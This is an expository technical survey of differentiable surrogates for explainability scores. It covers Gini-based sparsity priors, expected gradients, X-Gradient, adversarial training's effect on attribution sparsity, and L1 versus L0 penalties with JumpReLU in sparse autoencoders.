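# Differentiable surrogate objectives for explainability measures and how well they stand in for the originals

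## Why explanation scores are hard to optimise directly

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that aims to show why a model produced a particular output. Much of the field works with attributions. An attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, giving each feature's contribution to the output. Features might be the income, age and existing debt in a loan application, or the pixels in a photograph. A procedure that produces attributions is called an explainer, and dozens exist.

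Researchers grade attributions with numerical scores because nobody has the correct attribution to compare against. A score might measure how few features an attribution relies on, or how well it predicts what the model does when features are removed. Researchers may also want to train a model to improve its score. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the training objective, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that improves it. Many explanation scores do not change at all when the weights change slightly, so researchers train on a surrogate, a differentiable quantity that stands in for the score they want to improve (the target score), and hope that improving the surrogate also improves the target.

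### Explainers and the scores that grade them

The simplest explainer is the input gradient. If f(x) is the model's score for the class it predicts on input x, the attribution is ∇f(x), the rate at which that score changes as each feature changes. Integrated Gradients measures contributions relative to a baseline input b, such as a black image. It averages the gradients along the straight line from b to x and multiplies the average by the change in each feature:

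φ(x) = (x − b) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇f(b + t(x − b)) dt

Here ⊙ means multiplication feature by feature. The resulting numbers add up to f(x) − f(b).

LIME needs no gradients. It runs the model on many random variations of the input, fits a simple model (usually a linear one) to the outputs, and reports the coefficients. The literature often calls this simple model a surrogate too, but "local approximation" avoids confusion with surrogate objectives. SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which averages a feature's effect on the prediction over all the groups of other features it could join. Grad-CAM, an explainer for image networks, uses gradients to weight the feature maps of a late layer and produces a coarse heat map over regions of the image.

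These procedures rest on different assumptions, for instance about what it means for a feature to be absent. They often disagree, which is why there is demand for scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six explainers on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

The simplest sparsity score counts the features whose attribution exceeds a threshold. The Gini coefficient, the sparseness score that researchers usually report for attributions, instead measures how far the attributions are concentrated on a few features, without counting or using a threshold. Other scores compare feature rankings, either between two explainers or between an input and a slightly altered copy of it. The second comparison measures stability, meaning how little the explanation changes under a small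 change to the input. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each attribution with its rank and correlates the ranks. Top-k overlap, which some papers report as precision at k, is the share of the k most important features that two attributions have in common.

Removal tests aim to measure faithfulness, or how correctly an explanation reflects what the model computes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two common tests. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence after deleting the k features with the highest attributions, so a larger drop is better. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those k features, so a smaller drop is better. Insertion and deletion curves plot the model's confidence for every k as features are added or removed in order of importance, and the score is the area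 under the curve.

Not every score is a matter of counting or ordering. Infidelity, which Shanklin and colleagues also define, draws random perturbations I of the input and takes the average of

(φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

This is the squared difference between the change in output that the attribution predicts and the actual change. It is a smooth quadratic in φ, so gradient descent can minimise it easily.

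### Scores that stay flat and then jump

One explainer gives a model's three features the attribution (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) for a prediction. Another gives (0.60, 0.10, 0.30) for the same prediction, so it ranks the third feature above the second. Suppose training raises the third number in the first attribution and leaves the other two unchanged.

| Third number | Features above 0.25 | Top two features | Top-2 overlap with the second explainer | Spearman correlation with the second explainer |
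|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.24 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.29 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.31 | 3 | 1 and 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.40 | 3 | 1 and 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

As the third feature's attribution rises from 0.20 to 0.29, it covers nine tenths of the distance to the second feature's 0.30, but neither the overlap nor the correlation changes. Both jump when the attribution passes 0.30. Their derivatives are zero everywhere except at the jump, where they do not exist. Comprehensiveness with k = 2 can also take only two values along the path, because it deletes features 1 and 2 before the crossing and features 1 and 3 after it.

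By the chain rule, the gradient of an explanation score with respect to any weight w is the derivative of the score with respect to the attribution times the derivative of the attribution with respect to w. If the first factor is zero, the gradient is zero, however easily w could change the attribution. Blondel, Teboul and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking*, note that ranks are piecewise constant and have no useful derivative, while sorted values are piecewise linear and have usable slopes between their kinks. This matters for several explanation scores, because a score built from sorted values is much easier to optimise than one built from ranks.

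### Attributions that are already derivatives

The difficulty also depends on the explainer. If a neural network outputs the attribution, ordinary backpropagation can train that network. But if the attribution is the model's own input gradient, and the model is trained to improve that gradient's score, the training objective already contains a derivative, which gradient descent has to differentiate again.

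Let f(x) = v·ReLU(wx) be a single neuron with w positive, where ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is the most common activation function in neural networks. For positive x, f(x) = vwx, and the input gradient, which serves as the attribution, is vw. The derivative of this gradient is v with respect to w and w with respect to v, so training can change the attribution by changing the weights. Its derivative with respect to x is zero, because the attribution is the same for every positive x. The attribution then drops abruptly to zero when x turns negative. The input gradients of larger ReLU networks are also piecewise constant, because these networks are piecewise linear functions of their input.

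A penalty on the size of the input gradients, for example, trains normally in a ReLU network. Problems arise when a method uses the derivative of the attribution with respect to the input. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) encountered this in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, where they searched for barely visible changes to an image that would turn its explanation into a picture of their choice. The gradient guiding the search was proportional to the second derivative of ReLU, which vanishes. They replaced ReLU with Softplus during the search, then checked the finished image on the original ReLU network.

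Softplus is a rounded version of ReLU:

Softplus(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz))

The slope of softplus rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and its second derivative is positive everywhere, peaking at β/4 when z = 0. A larger β brings softplus closer to ReLU but concentrates the curvature in a narrower band around z = 0. At β = 100, the second derivative is 25 at z = 0 and about 0.005 at z = ±0.1. If β is too large, the second derivative is close to zero for most inputs, which brings back the original problem with ReLU.

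The same obstacle appears in adversarial training of explanations. Adversarial training, in its ordinary form, trains a model on the worst input near each training example instead of on the example itself. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, give the standard formula:

min over f of E[ max over x′ near x of L(f(x′), y) ]

An attack algorithm approximately solves the inner maximisation by searching within a distance ε of the input x for an x′ that maximises the prediction loss L, given the correct label y. The outer step then adjusts the model's weights. To protect explanations, researchers can replace L in the inner step with the distance between the attributions at x and x′. For gradient attributions, the attack then needs the derivative of the attribution with respect to the input, which ReLU sets to zero.

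Second derivatives are also slow to compute. The Hessian, the full matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input, takes one backward pass through the network per pixel. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) avoid most of this work when they need only the Hessian's overall size. They draw a random vector, take its dot product with the input gradient, and differentiate the result, which takes two backward passes. Averaged over random vectors, the squared length of the resulting gradient equals the squared size of the Hessian. Tang and colleagues avoid second derivatives entirely by constraining only the model's predictions at points around each input.

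### Five ways to build a surrogate

The most direct remedy is to smooth the hard step. In a count, each feature contributes 1 if its attribution exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. A logistic curve can replace that jump:

s(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Tu))

where u is the attribution minus the threshold and T is the temperature. A larger T gives a sharper step (many papers define temperature the other way round). This curve is also the slope of Softplus, with T in the place of β. For the attribution (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) with a threshold of 0.25, T = 10 gives contributions of 0.92, 0.62 and 0.38 where the true ones are 1, 1 and 0. The sum, 1.92, is close to the true count of 2 only because the errors offset each other. At T = 100 each contribution is within 0.01 of the truth. But consider a feature with an attribution of 0.05, well below the threshold: the slope that could move it is about 1 at T =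 10 and about 0.0000002 at T = 100. Accuracy and a usable gradient pull in opposite directions, and there is no setting of T that gives both everywhere.

Adding random noise can also smooth a jump, because the average over many noisy trials changes gradually. *EXACT* (Karpukhin, Dereka and Kolesnikov, 2022) makes classification accuracy differentiable this way. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) adds noise to an attribution before selecting its top k features, as part of a method for training on the area under the insertion curve.

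Another option is to replace the target's formula with a related quantity that is differentiable. For example, cosine similarity between two attributions can stand in for their rank correlation. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains an explainer on one correlation, between the summed attributions of a set of features and the effect of removing that set, in place of ten different faithfulness scores. Training on such substitutes is stable and takes little compute. Their construction doesn't guarantee that they stay close to the target, so this has to be proved or measured.

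A surrogate that bounds the original measure gives a guarantee in one direction. Dombrowski and colleagues' 2020 paper proves that if the Hessian's size never exceeds H*, the input gradient can change by at most H* times the length of the path between two inputs. Reducing the Hessian's size therefore lowers the limit on how unstable the explanation can be. But the bound can be loose, so it can fall a long way before the actual instability does. Their bound for Softplus networks grows without limit as β increases and the network approaches an ordinary ReLU network, and they had to derive a different bound for ReLU, which depends only on the weights.

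Some explanation scores have no formula worth smoothing into a differentiable one. For example, the length of the decision tree that best imitates a model is the output of a tree-growing algorithm. Researchers can instead collect many models with their scores, train a second network to predict the score, and differentiate that network. Its predictions are reliable only near the models it learned from, and training the original model moves it away from them.

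Finally, a straight-through estimator keeps the hard step but uses an artificial gradient for it. The forward pass uses the true count or the true top-k set, while the backward pass treats the step as if it were a smooth curve or a straight line. The score computed during training is exact, but the updates don't follow its gradient, and they may not follow the gradient of any function.

### Three tests for a surrogate

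Approximation error is how far the surrogate and the target score differ, in value or in ordering, on the same explanations. It is useful to separate the two because an approximation can preserve the ordering while getting the values badly wrong. For example, the soft ranks of Blondel and colleagues never put two features in the wrong order, however strong the smoothing, but with enough smoothing they all move towards the average rank.

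A surrogate transfers if training on it improves the target score on data not used in training. It may not transfer even when its approximation error is small. Karpukhin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on ten tabular datasets, using a smoothed version of accuracy as the surrogate. It gave the best or joint best accuracy on nine of the training sets. On held-out data, it was best or joint best for six datasets, and a standard implementation of logistic regression was for seven.

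A target measure is valid if a better score means a better explanation, however closely a surrogate approximates it. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, although all three are meant to measure faithfulness. Optimising a perfect surrogate for one can therefore worsen the scores on the other two. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares established scores with a direct test of how well predictors built from the explanations reproduce the model's outputs on new data. Pooled over all its experiments, the test correlated at 0.63 with faithfulness correlation, a removal-based score, and at only 0.19 with sparseness. Training for sparseness may be worthwhile for readability, but on these figures it is a poor way to improve faithfulness.

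### Consistency, and why it is not automatic

Surrogates are used in the hope that minimising them also minimises the target. Statistical learning theory calls a surrogate consistent when this holds. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) defines consistency as the requirement that, for any sequence of models whose surrogate loss approaches its lowest possible value, the target loss also approaches its lowest possible value. The condition for consistency is mild in binary classification, where a convex surrogate of the usual kind is consistent if and only if it is differentiable at zero and slopes downwards there.

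Minimising a surrogate loss may not give the best answer once a top-k set is involved. *On the Consistency of Top-k Surrogate Losses* (Yang and Koyejo, 2019) studies classifiers that may name k classes and count as correct if the true one is among them. Its counterexample has eleven classes and k = 2. Two classes have probability 1/8 each and the other nine have 1/12 each, so the best answer is to name the first two. But several losses that resemble the hinge loss, the standard loss of support vector machines, reach their minimum when all eleven scores are equal. Raising the scores of the two leading classes by a small amount a lowers the loss by a/2 in the quarter of cases where one of them is the true class, and raises it by a in the other three quarters. The expected loss rises by 0.625a, so training pushes the two scores back down and the model doesn't learn which classes are most likely.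 These losses include convex upper bounds that earlier researchers had proposed specifically for top-k problems.

A consistent surrogate can still fail if the model is too limited to reach the ideal solution. Karpukhin and colleagues give an example with three points on a line, at −0.25, 0 and 0.25, of which only the last belongs to the positive class. The model's only adjustable parameter is a threshold, and any threshold between 0 and 0.25 classifies all three points correctly. Cross-entropy, the most widely used classification loss, is lowest at a threshold of 0.7, which misclassifies the positive point. Yang and Koyejo show that cross-entropy is consistent for top-k error when the model can be any function, but not when it must be linear. Research on H-consistency, where H is the set of available models, aims to provide guarantees for such restricted cases.

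A surrogate loss can also have its minimum in the right place and still lead to wrong decisions, because training only gets close to the minimum. *Consistency Conditions for Differentiable Surrogate Losses* (Khurana, Kimpara and colleagues, 2025) constructs a loss for a classifier that may abstain when it is unsure. On a coin-flip example, the loss is lowest at an output of exactly 0, which means "abstain", the right decision. An output of 0.001 has almost the same loss but means "positive", which is wrong, so the trained model may never abstain. Smoothing the sharp point of this loss at 0 fixes the problem, but the paper also shows that differentiability is not enough in general. With outputs of two or more dimensions, a smooth convex loss can have all the right minimisers and still be inconsistent.

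These theorems concern classification losses, and explanation scores have little comparable theory. In *DeepFaith*, one of the few attempts, Guo and colleagues prove that an explainer maximising their correlation for every input and every collection of feature subsets would also be optimal on all ten faithfulness scores. They assume that such an explainer exists, and the network they train only approximates it. The theorem gives no guarantee for such approximations, so the evidence has to come from measuring the target scores.

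## Making feature attributions sparse with the Gini coefficient

An explanation that credits three features is easier to read and check than one that divides the credit among a hundred. The most direct measure of this sparsity is the number of non-zero attributions, but that count provides no useful gradient for training. It also barely distinguishes one neural network from another, because attributions are rarely exactly zero and the count is usually close to the total number of features. The Gini coefficient avoids both problems, and some researchers train on it directly.

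### How the Gini coefficient works

Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally a population shares its income. For an explanation, features take the place of people and the sizes of their attributions take the place of incomes. If a₁, …, a_d are the absolute values of the d attributions, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |aᵢ − aⱼ| / (2d Σᵢ aᵢ)

G is 0 when all the attributions have the same size, and 1 − 1/d when only one feature has a nonzero attribution. Doubling every attribution leaves G unchanged.

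Sorting the values from the smallest, a₍₁₎, to the largest, a₍d₎, gives an equivalent formula, in which S is their sum:

G = 1 − (2/(dS)) Σₖ (d − k + ½) a₍ₖ₎

The Gini coefficient G is computed from sorted values, so it has usable derivatives. For d features whose values sum to S, the derivative with respect to the k-th smallest value is ((2k − 1)/d − 1 − G)/S. The attribution (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) has a Gini of 0.20, and the derivatives for its three features are about 0.47, −0.20 and −0.87. Training to increase G therefore raises the largest attribution and lowers the other two, the smallest one fastest. The derivative is undefined only where two attributions tie or one equals zero, and there the software picks a value between the slopes on either side. As G rises, fewer features have a positive derivative. With 100 features, the derivative is positive for the 25 largest attributions at a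 Gini of 0.5 and for only the ten largest at 0.8.

The Gini coefficient and the count of non-zero entries can rank two explanations in opposite orders. The attribution (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) has a Gini of 0.60 and four non-zero entries, while (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) has a Gini of 0.50 and two, so the first is sparser by the Gini but not by the count. Counting only attributions above 0.1 would give one for the first and two for the second, which agrees with the Gini. The right score depends on the purpose. A reader who wants to know what mattered most can ignore the three entries of 0.05, but a hospital that has to pay for a test to obtain each feature would still have to pay for those three.

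A simpler penalty would be the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute attributions, but it also rewards small attributions. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* that it can give the less sparse of two models the lower penalty. A model with an attribution of 1 on a single feature gets a penalty of 1, while a model with 0.005 on each of 100 features gets 0.5. The Gini coefficient ignores overall scale and gives the first model nearly the highest possible score and the second model 0.

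### Attribution priors and expected gradients

Erion and colleagues introduced the name "attribution prior" for a regulariser that acts on a model's attributions instead of its weights:

training loss = prediction loss + λ Ω(attributions)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty Ω. Earlier penalties of this kind required a person to specify which features should matter. For sparsity, Erion and colleagues set Ω to −2G, where G is the Gini coefficient of the features' mean absolute attributions over the data. Minimising the loss therefore increases G, and training determines which features the model keeps.

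They also needed an explainer cheap enough to run at every training step. Integrated Gradients typically takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input, and its result depends on the choice of baseline. With a black image as the baseline, for instance, black pixels always get an attribution of zero. Expected gradients replaces the fixed baseline with examples x′ drawn at random from the data:

φᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ]

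The average is over x′ and a random position t between 0 and 1 on the line from x′ to x. Each random draw takes one gradient calculation. Erion and colleagues found in their image experiments that a single draw per input was enough, because the errors average out over many training steps. The errors cancel less in the sparsity penalty, which takes absolute values before averaging. If a feature's true attribution is 0 and the single-draw estimates alternate between +1 and −1, its mean absolute attribution comes out as 1.

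Erion and colleagues tested the sparsity prior on a US health survey from the 1970s. They predicted whether a patient would be alive ten years later from 35 variables, which became 118 features after encoding. They trained small networks on only 100 patients, used another 100 to choose λ, and tested on the rest of the 13,000. The training set was small enough that they could use all 100 patients as baselines. They repeated this 200 times with new random samples. The Gini prior gave better test predictions than every established regulariser they tried, including L1 penalties on the weights, dropout and an L1 penalty on the input gradients. It also gave the sparsest models. An L1 penalty on all the weights came closest in predictive performance, and the p-value for the difference was about 0.00003. Adding an L1 penalty to the Gini prior made no significant difference.

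The choice of explainer mattered as much as the penalty. When Erion and colleagues applied the same Gini penalty to plain input gradients, the models became sparser but predicted no better than models with ordinary weight penalties. A plain gradient can be close to zero for an important feature if the model's output has levelled off at that input, so a network can satisfy the penalty and still rely on the feature. Expected gradients makes this harder because it averages gradients along the paths from other examples to the input.

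### Sparse on average and sparse for each prediction

Erion and colleagues trained for and measured sparsity in the averaged attributions. They call this global sparsity, meaning that the model uses few features overall. They distinguish it from local sparsity, where each prediction depends on few features but different predictions may depend on different ones.

Suppose a model has four features and uses a different one for each of four patients. Each explanation contains a single feature and has a Gini coefficient of 0.75, the maximum for four features. The averaged attribution is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which has a Gini coefficient of 0. The prior would penalise this model heavily, even though each explanation is as short as possible.

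The global score can also be high when an individual's explanation is not sparse, though this failure is milder. If nine patients have the attribution (1, 0, 0, 0) and a tenth has (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the average is (0.91, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). Its Gini is 0.72, close to the maximum, but the tenth patient's explanation has a Gini of 0. The failure is limited because the Gini of the averaged attributions can never exceed the mean of the individual Ginis, weighted by each explanation's total attribution. A high global score therefore guarantees that most of the attribution sits in sparse explanations, but an individual whose attributions are all small may still have an explanation that is not sparse.

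Averages can also describe single predictions poorly. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP attributions for a model's internal features with the effects of removing or amplifying those features. Attributions calculated for each example matched the direction of these effects better than attributions averaged over the data.

### X-Gradient

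Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, found a class of networks for which Integrated Gradients needs only one gradient calculation. The networks must satisfy f(αx) = αf(x) for every α ≥ 0, so that doubling the input doubles the output. Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives ∇f(αx) = ∇f(x) for positive α, which means that the gradient is the same all along the line from zero to x. With a baseline of zero, the integral then reduces to

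φᵢ(x) = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Hesse and colleagues call this attribution X-Gradient. A ReLU network with ordinary pooling layers satisfies the condition once its bias terms, the constants added in each layer, are removed. Removing them reduced accuracy only slightly on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.2 million photographs. The share of images with the correct class among the top five guesses fell from 79.2% to 78.5% for the AlexNet network, and from 92.6% to 91.1% for ResNet-50.

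Hesse and colleagues then repeated the mortality experiment with the same Gini prior. X-Gradient led to better test predictions than the other explainers that use one gradient calculation, including expected gradients with a single draw. Expected gradients needed about 32 draws to match it and did slightly better with more. At a larger scale, they timed the training of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with each explainer on one graphics processor. Training with expected gradients at 32 draws took about 130 times as long as with X-Gradient, which meant months rather than days.

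The main drawback of X-Gradient is its fixed baseline of zero. A feature whose value is zero always receives an attribution of zero, which brings back the problem with black pixels that expected gradients had removed. This is easier to accept for standardised medical data, where zero represents the average patient, than for images. A network without biases must also output zero when all its inputs are zero, and Hesse and colleagues recommend checking that a given model performs acceptably without biases.

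### Sparsity from adversarial training

Adversarial training can make attributions sparser even though its loss contains no sparsity term. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, a paper first posted in 2018, explain why for models with one layer. Such a model scores an input by w·x, the label y is +1 or −1, and the loss is g(−y w·x) for some increasing convex function g. If an attacker may change every feature by up to ε, the most harmful choice is to move each one by the full ε against the correct label. The loss then becomes

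g(ε Σᵢ|wᵢ| − y w·x)

The loss now contains an L1 penalty on the weights. Chalasani and colleagues define a feature's strength as the average of y·xᵢ after centring the feature between the two classes. They prove that if a feature is independent of the others given the label, an average training step shrinks its weight whenever its strength, measured in the direction of the weight, is below ε. With ε = 0.1, the weight of a feature with strength 0.05 shrinks, while the weight of one with strength 0.5 can keep growing. The theorem describes a single average step, so it does not identify the final model. Sparse weights give sparse explanations because, in a one-layer model, a feature's Integrated Gradients attribution is proportional to its weight times its distance from the baseline.

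The experiments also covered models with more than one layer. Chalasani and colleagues measured local sparsity by calculating the Gini coefficient of each test example's Integrated Gradients attribution and averaging the results. The table compares the gains over ordinary training with those from an L1 penalty on the weights.

| Dataset | Model | Gini gain, adversarial training | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, L1 on weights | Accuracy lost |
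|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Deep network | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Deep network | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Deep network | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom (tabular) | Logistic regression | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase (tabular) | Logistic regression | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

The two methods are nearly equal for logistic regression, where a zero weight means a zero attribution. The L1 penalty has much less effect in the deep networks, because a pixel can influence the output through many paths and removing some weights leaves other paths open.

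Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend the theory to two-layer networks. Their core argument is that if every feature can change by ε, the model's output can change by about ε Σᵢ|∂f/∂xᵢ|, which is ε times the L1 norm of the input gradient, so resisting the attack means keeping that norm small. They prove that, as the data and the network grow and ε shrinks at a suitable rate, training selects from the most accurate classifiers one that minimises the average L1 norm of its gradients plus a measure of its complexity. The proof concerns a close variant of adversarial training and requires comparably strong weight decay (a penalty on the size of the weights).

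Their experiments support this explanation. In ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, larger values of ε gave sparser gradients, including by Hoyer sparsity, which, like the Gini coefficient, ignores overall scale. Sparsity did not increase when they limited the Euclidean length of the attack instead of the change to each pixel. That attack penalises the Euclidean length of the gradient, and this penalty does not favour zeros.

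Erion and colleagues had also tried the average L1 norm of the input gradients as a penalty. Absolute values can be averaged over the data before or after they are summed over the features, with the same result. In the mortality experiment, this penalty did poorly on both prediction and sparsity. The two findings are compatible, because Erion and colleagues scored the averaged expected gradients of models trained on 100 patients, while Lunk and colleagues scored individual gradients in image networks trained on far more data. But a penalty that produces one of these kinds of sparsity may not produce the other.

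Adversarial training does not always make attributions much sparser. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that it raised the Gini of input gradients from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, while accuracy fell by ten percentage points. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the Gini rose only from 0.51 to 0.53 and accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8%. Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller is Better*, found that adversarial training of classifiers on photographs of traffic signs raised the Gini by 0.01 to 0.03 for German signs and lowered it by 0.03 to 0.05 for American ones. With an ε ten times larger, the Gini for the American signs still fell slightly.

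### Sparsity and faithfulness

An explainer could maximize the Gini coefficient by setting every attribution except the largest to zero, but this would reveal nothing new about the model. Attribution priors and adversarial training avoid this by changing the model instead of the explainer. The sparse explanation must still be faithful to the changed model, which may be less accurate than the original.

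Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) study a related conflict in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They measure a heat map's complexity by its average spatial frequency, which is high when attributions change abruptly from one pixel to the next. They argue that explainers such as SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, in effect explain a smoother model than the real one. They call the difference between the two models' gradients the explanation gap and estimate it from the change in average frequency. For a ReLU network trained on ImageNette, plain gradients had a complexity of 0.390 (in units of 0.0001) and a gap of zero. SmoothGrad reduced the complexity to 0.286 but produced a gap of 0.104. Training the network with Softplus instead of ReLU reduced the complexity of plain gradients to 0.202, still with no gap.

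This is good evidence that changing the model can simplify explanations more than smoothing them afterwards. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the gap is zero by definition for plain gradients, whether or not they highlight the pixels the model relies on. The result also doesn't carry over to the Gini coefficient, because low-frequency heat maps need not be sparse. A uniform grey map has the lowest possible frequency and a Gini of zero, and a map with one bright pixel is as sparse as possible but full of high frequencies.

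Suwal and colleagues measured sparsity and faithfulness in the same models and found that the faithfulness score could improve while sparsity barely changed. Besides adversarial training, they tried pruning, which removes a share of the network's weights, in this case 10% to 20%. Pruning after training changed the Gini coefficient by at most 0.01, yet on the American signs the pruned models did better on a removal test called ROAD. This test deletes the most important pixels first, replaces them with values estimated from neighbouring pixels, and tracks how fast accuracy falls. A faster fall counts as greater faithfulness. It may also mean that pruned networks cope less well with damaged images, since the test compares different models as well as different explanations.

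Concentrating an explanation in the right place doesn't guarantee that it is faithful either. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a brain-scan classifier to produce consistent Grad-CAM maps when the image was flipped or cropped. The share of the heat map's total that fell inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third removal score stayed at 0.57. The study covers one dataset and one random seed, so the small differences may be noise, but they show no general gain in faithfulness.

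Bhusal and colleagues also found that adversarial training made explanations less stable by one measure. Explanations became steadier when they added noise to the image, but a score that compares the change in the explanation with the change in the model's output got worse on all three datasets, for both input gradients and Integrated Gradients. Adding a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps restored some of the lost stability and kept nearly all the sparsity, and they report no loss of faithfulness on ROAD. In a study with 65 participants, people rated the resulting maps as more sufficient and more trustworthy. These ratings are good evidence that the maps are easier to read, which was the original reason for wanting sparsity, but not that they are faithful, because participants cannot tell from a heat map which pixels the network used.

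## Counting active features in sparse autoencoders and learned masks

Researchers can train directly on the Gini coefficient because it changes continuously with the attributions and has a usable gradient almost everywhere. A count of active features has neither property, but it is the standard sparsity score for sparse autoencoders, which explain a language model's internal activations rather than its inputs.

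A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words). At every layer it represents each token by a vector of activations, typically a few thousand numbers that mean little individually. A common hypothesis is that the model stores each concept as a direction in this space, and fits in more concepts than there are dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to recover those directions with an encoder and a decoder:

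f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list f of non-negative numbers called latents. The decoder builds a reconstruction x̂ by adding up one direction per active latent, each scaled by the latent's value. For the token "Paris", a good SAE might activate latents for capital cities and for France while tens of thousands of others stay at zero. Many papers call the latents "features", but that word is better kept for the concepts the model represents, which an SAE's latents may not match.

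The target score is L0, the number of active latents per token. An SAE that may use more latents can reconstruct better, so training has to balance the two aims:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

Ideally S would be L0 itself. Early SAEs used ReLU for σ and the L1 norm of the latents for S.

### The bias of the L1 penalty

Consider a single latent whose correct value is x. With an L1 penalty of strength c, training looks for the f that minimises

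(x − f)² + c|f|

For positive f, the derivative is −2(x − f) + c, which is zero at f = x − c/2. If x = 1 and c = 0.4, the latent ends up at 0.8. An L0 penalty with the same coefficient adds 0.4 to the loss for any non-zero value, so the best non-zero value is exactly 1. The total loss is then 0.4, compared with 1 if the latent is off, so the latent stays at 1.

This underestimate, known as shrinkage, gets worse as the SAE gets sparser. At c = 0.4, the L1 penalty switches off only values below 0.2, while the L0 penalty switches off everything below about 0.63. To remove the same values, the L1 penalty would need c ≈ 1.26, which would shrink a correct value of 1 to 0.37. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that shrinkage makes the activation strengths of L1-trained SAEs systematically too low. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) measure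 this bias with γ, the number the reconstructions must be divided by to come closest to the originals. An unbiased SAE has γ = 1, and the one-latent example has γ = 0.8.

Training can also lower the L1 penalty without reducing the number of active latents. If it divides every encoder output by ten and multiplies the decoder directions by ten, the reconstruction and L0 stay the same, but the L1 penalty falls by 90%. The usual remedy is to fix the length of the decoder directions, as *Llama Scope* (2024) does by resetting them to length 1 after every training batch. Another is to multiply each latent by the length of its decoder direction before adding up the penalty. Both remedies prevent this rescaling from lowering the penalty, but the penalty still shrinks the latents' activations.

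A penalty that ignores scale avoids both problems. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses a version of Hoyer sparsity, (‖z‖₁/‖z‖₂ − 1)/(√n − 1), where z holds one latent's activations on n tokens after subtracting a learned offset. The penalty is 0 if the latent responds to a single token and 1 if it responds equally to all n.

### JumpReLU and the straight-through gradient

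Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained on L0 itself. They gave each latent a learned threshold θ and replaced ReLU with

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

where z is the encoder's output before the activation function. An ordinary ReLU lets through weak positive values that appear when the feature is absent. Lowering the encoder's bias removes them but also lowers the genuine values. A threshold removes the weak values and leaves the rest untouched.

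L0 is now the sum of H(z − θ) over the latents, where H is a step from 0 to 1. Its derivative with respect to θ is zero almost everywhere, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues substituted pseudo-derivatives in the backward pass:

∂H(z − θ)/∂θ ≈ −(1/ε) K((z − θ)/ε)

∂JumpReLU(z)/∂θ ≈ −(θ/ε) K((z − θ)/ε)

K equals 1 between −½ and ½ and 0 elsewhere. Activations were rescaled to a mean square of 1 and the bandwidth ε was 0.001, so a token affects the threshold only if its z is within 0.0005 of it.

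The formulas make sense once the count is averaged over tokens. Suppose 0.5% of tokens have z values in an interval of width 0.01 near the threshold. Raising θ by 0.01 then lowers the average count by 0.005, a slope of −0.5. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, about two fall inside the window of width 0.001. Each contributes −1,000, so the batch average is again about −0.5. An estimate from two tokens is noisy. A wider window would include more tokens, but it would introduce bias because the slope may vary across it.

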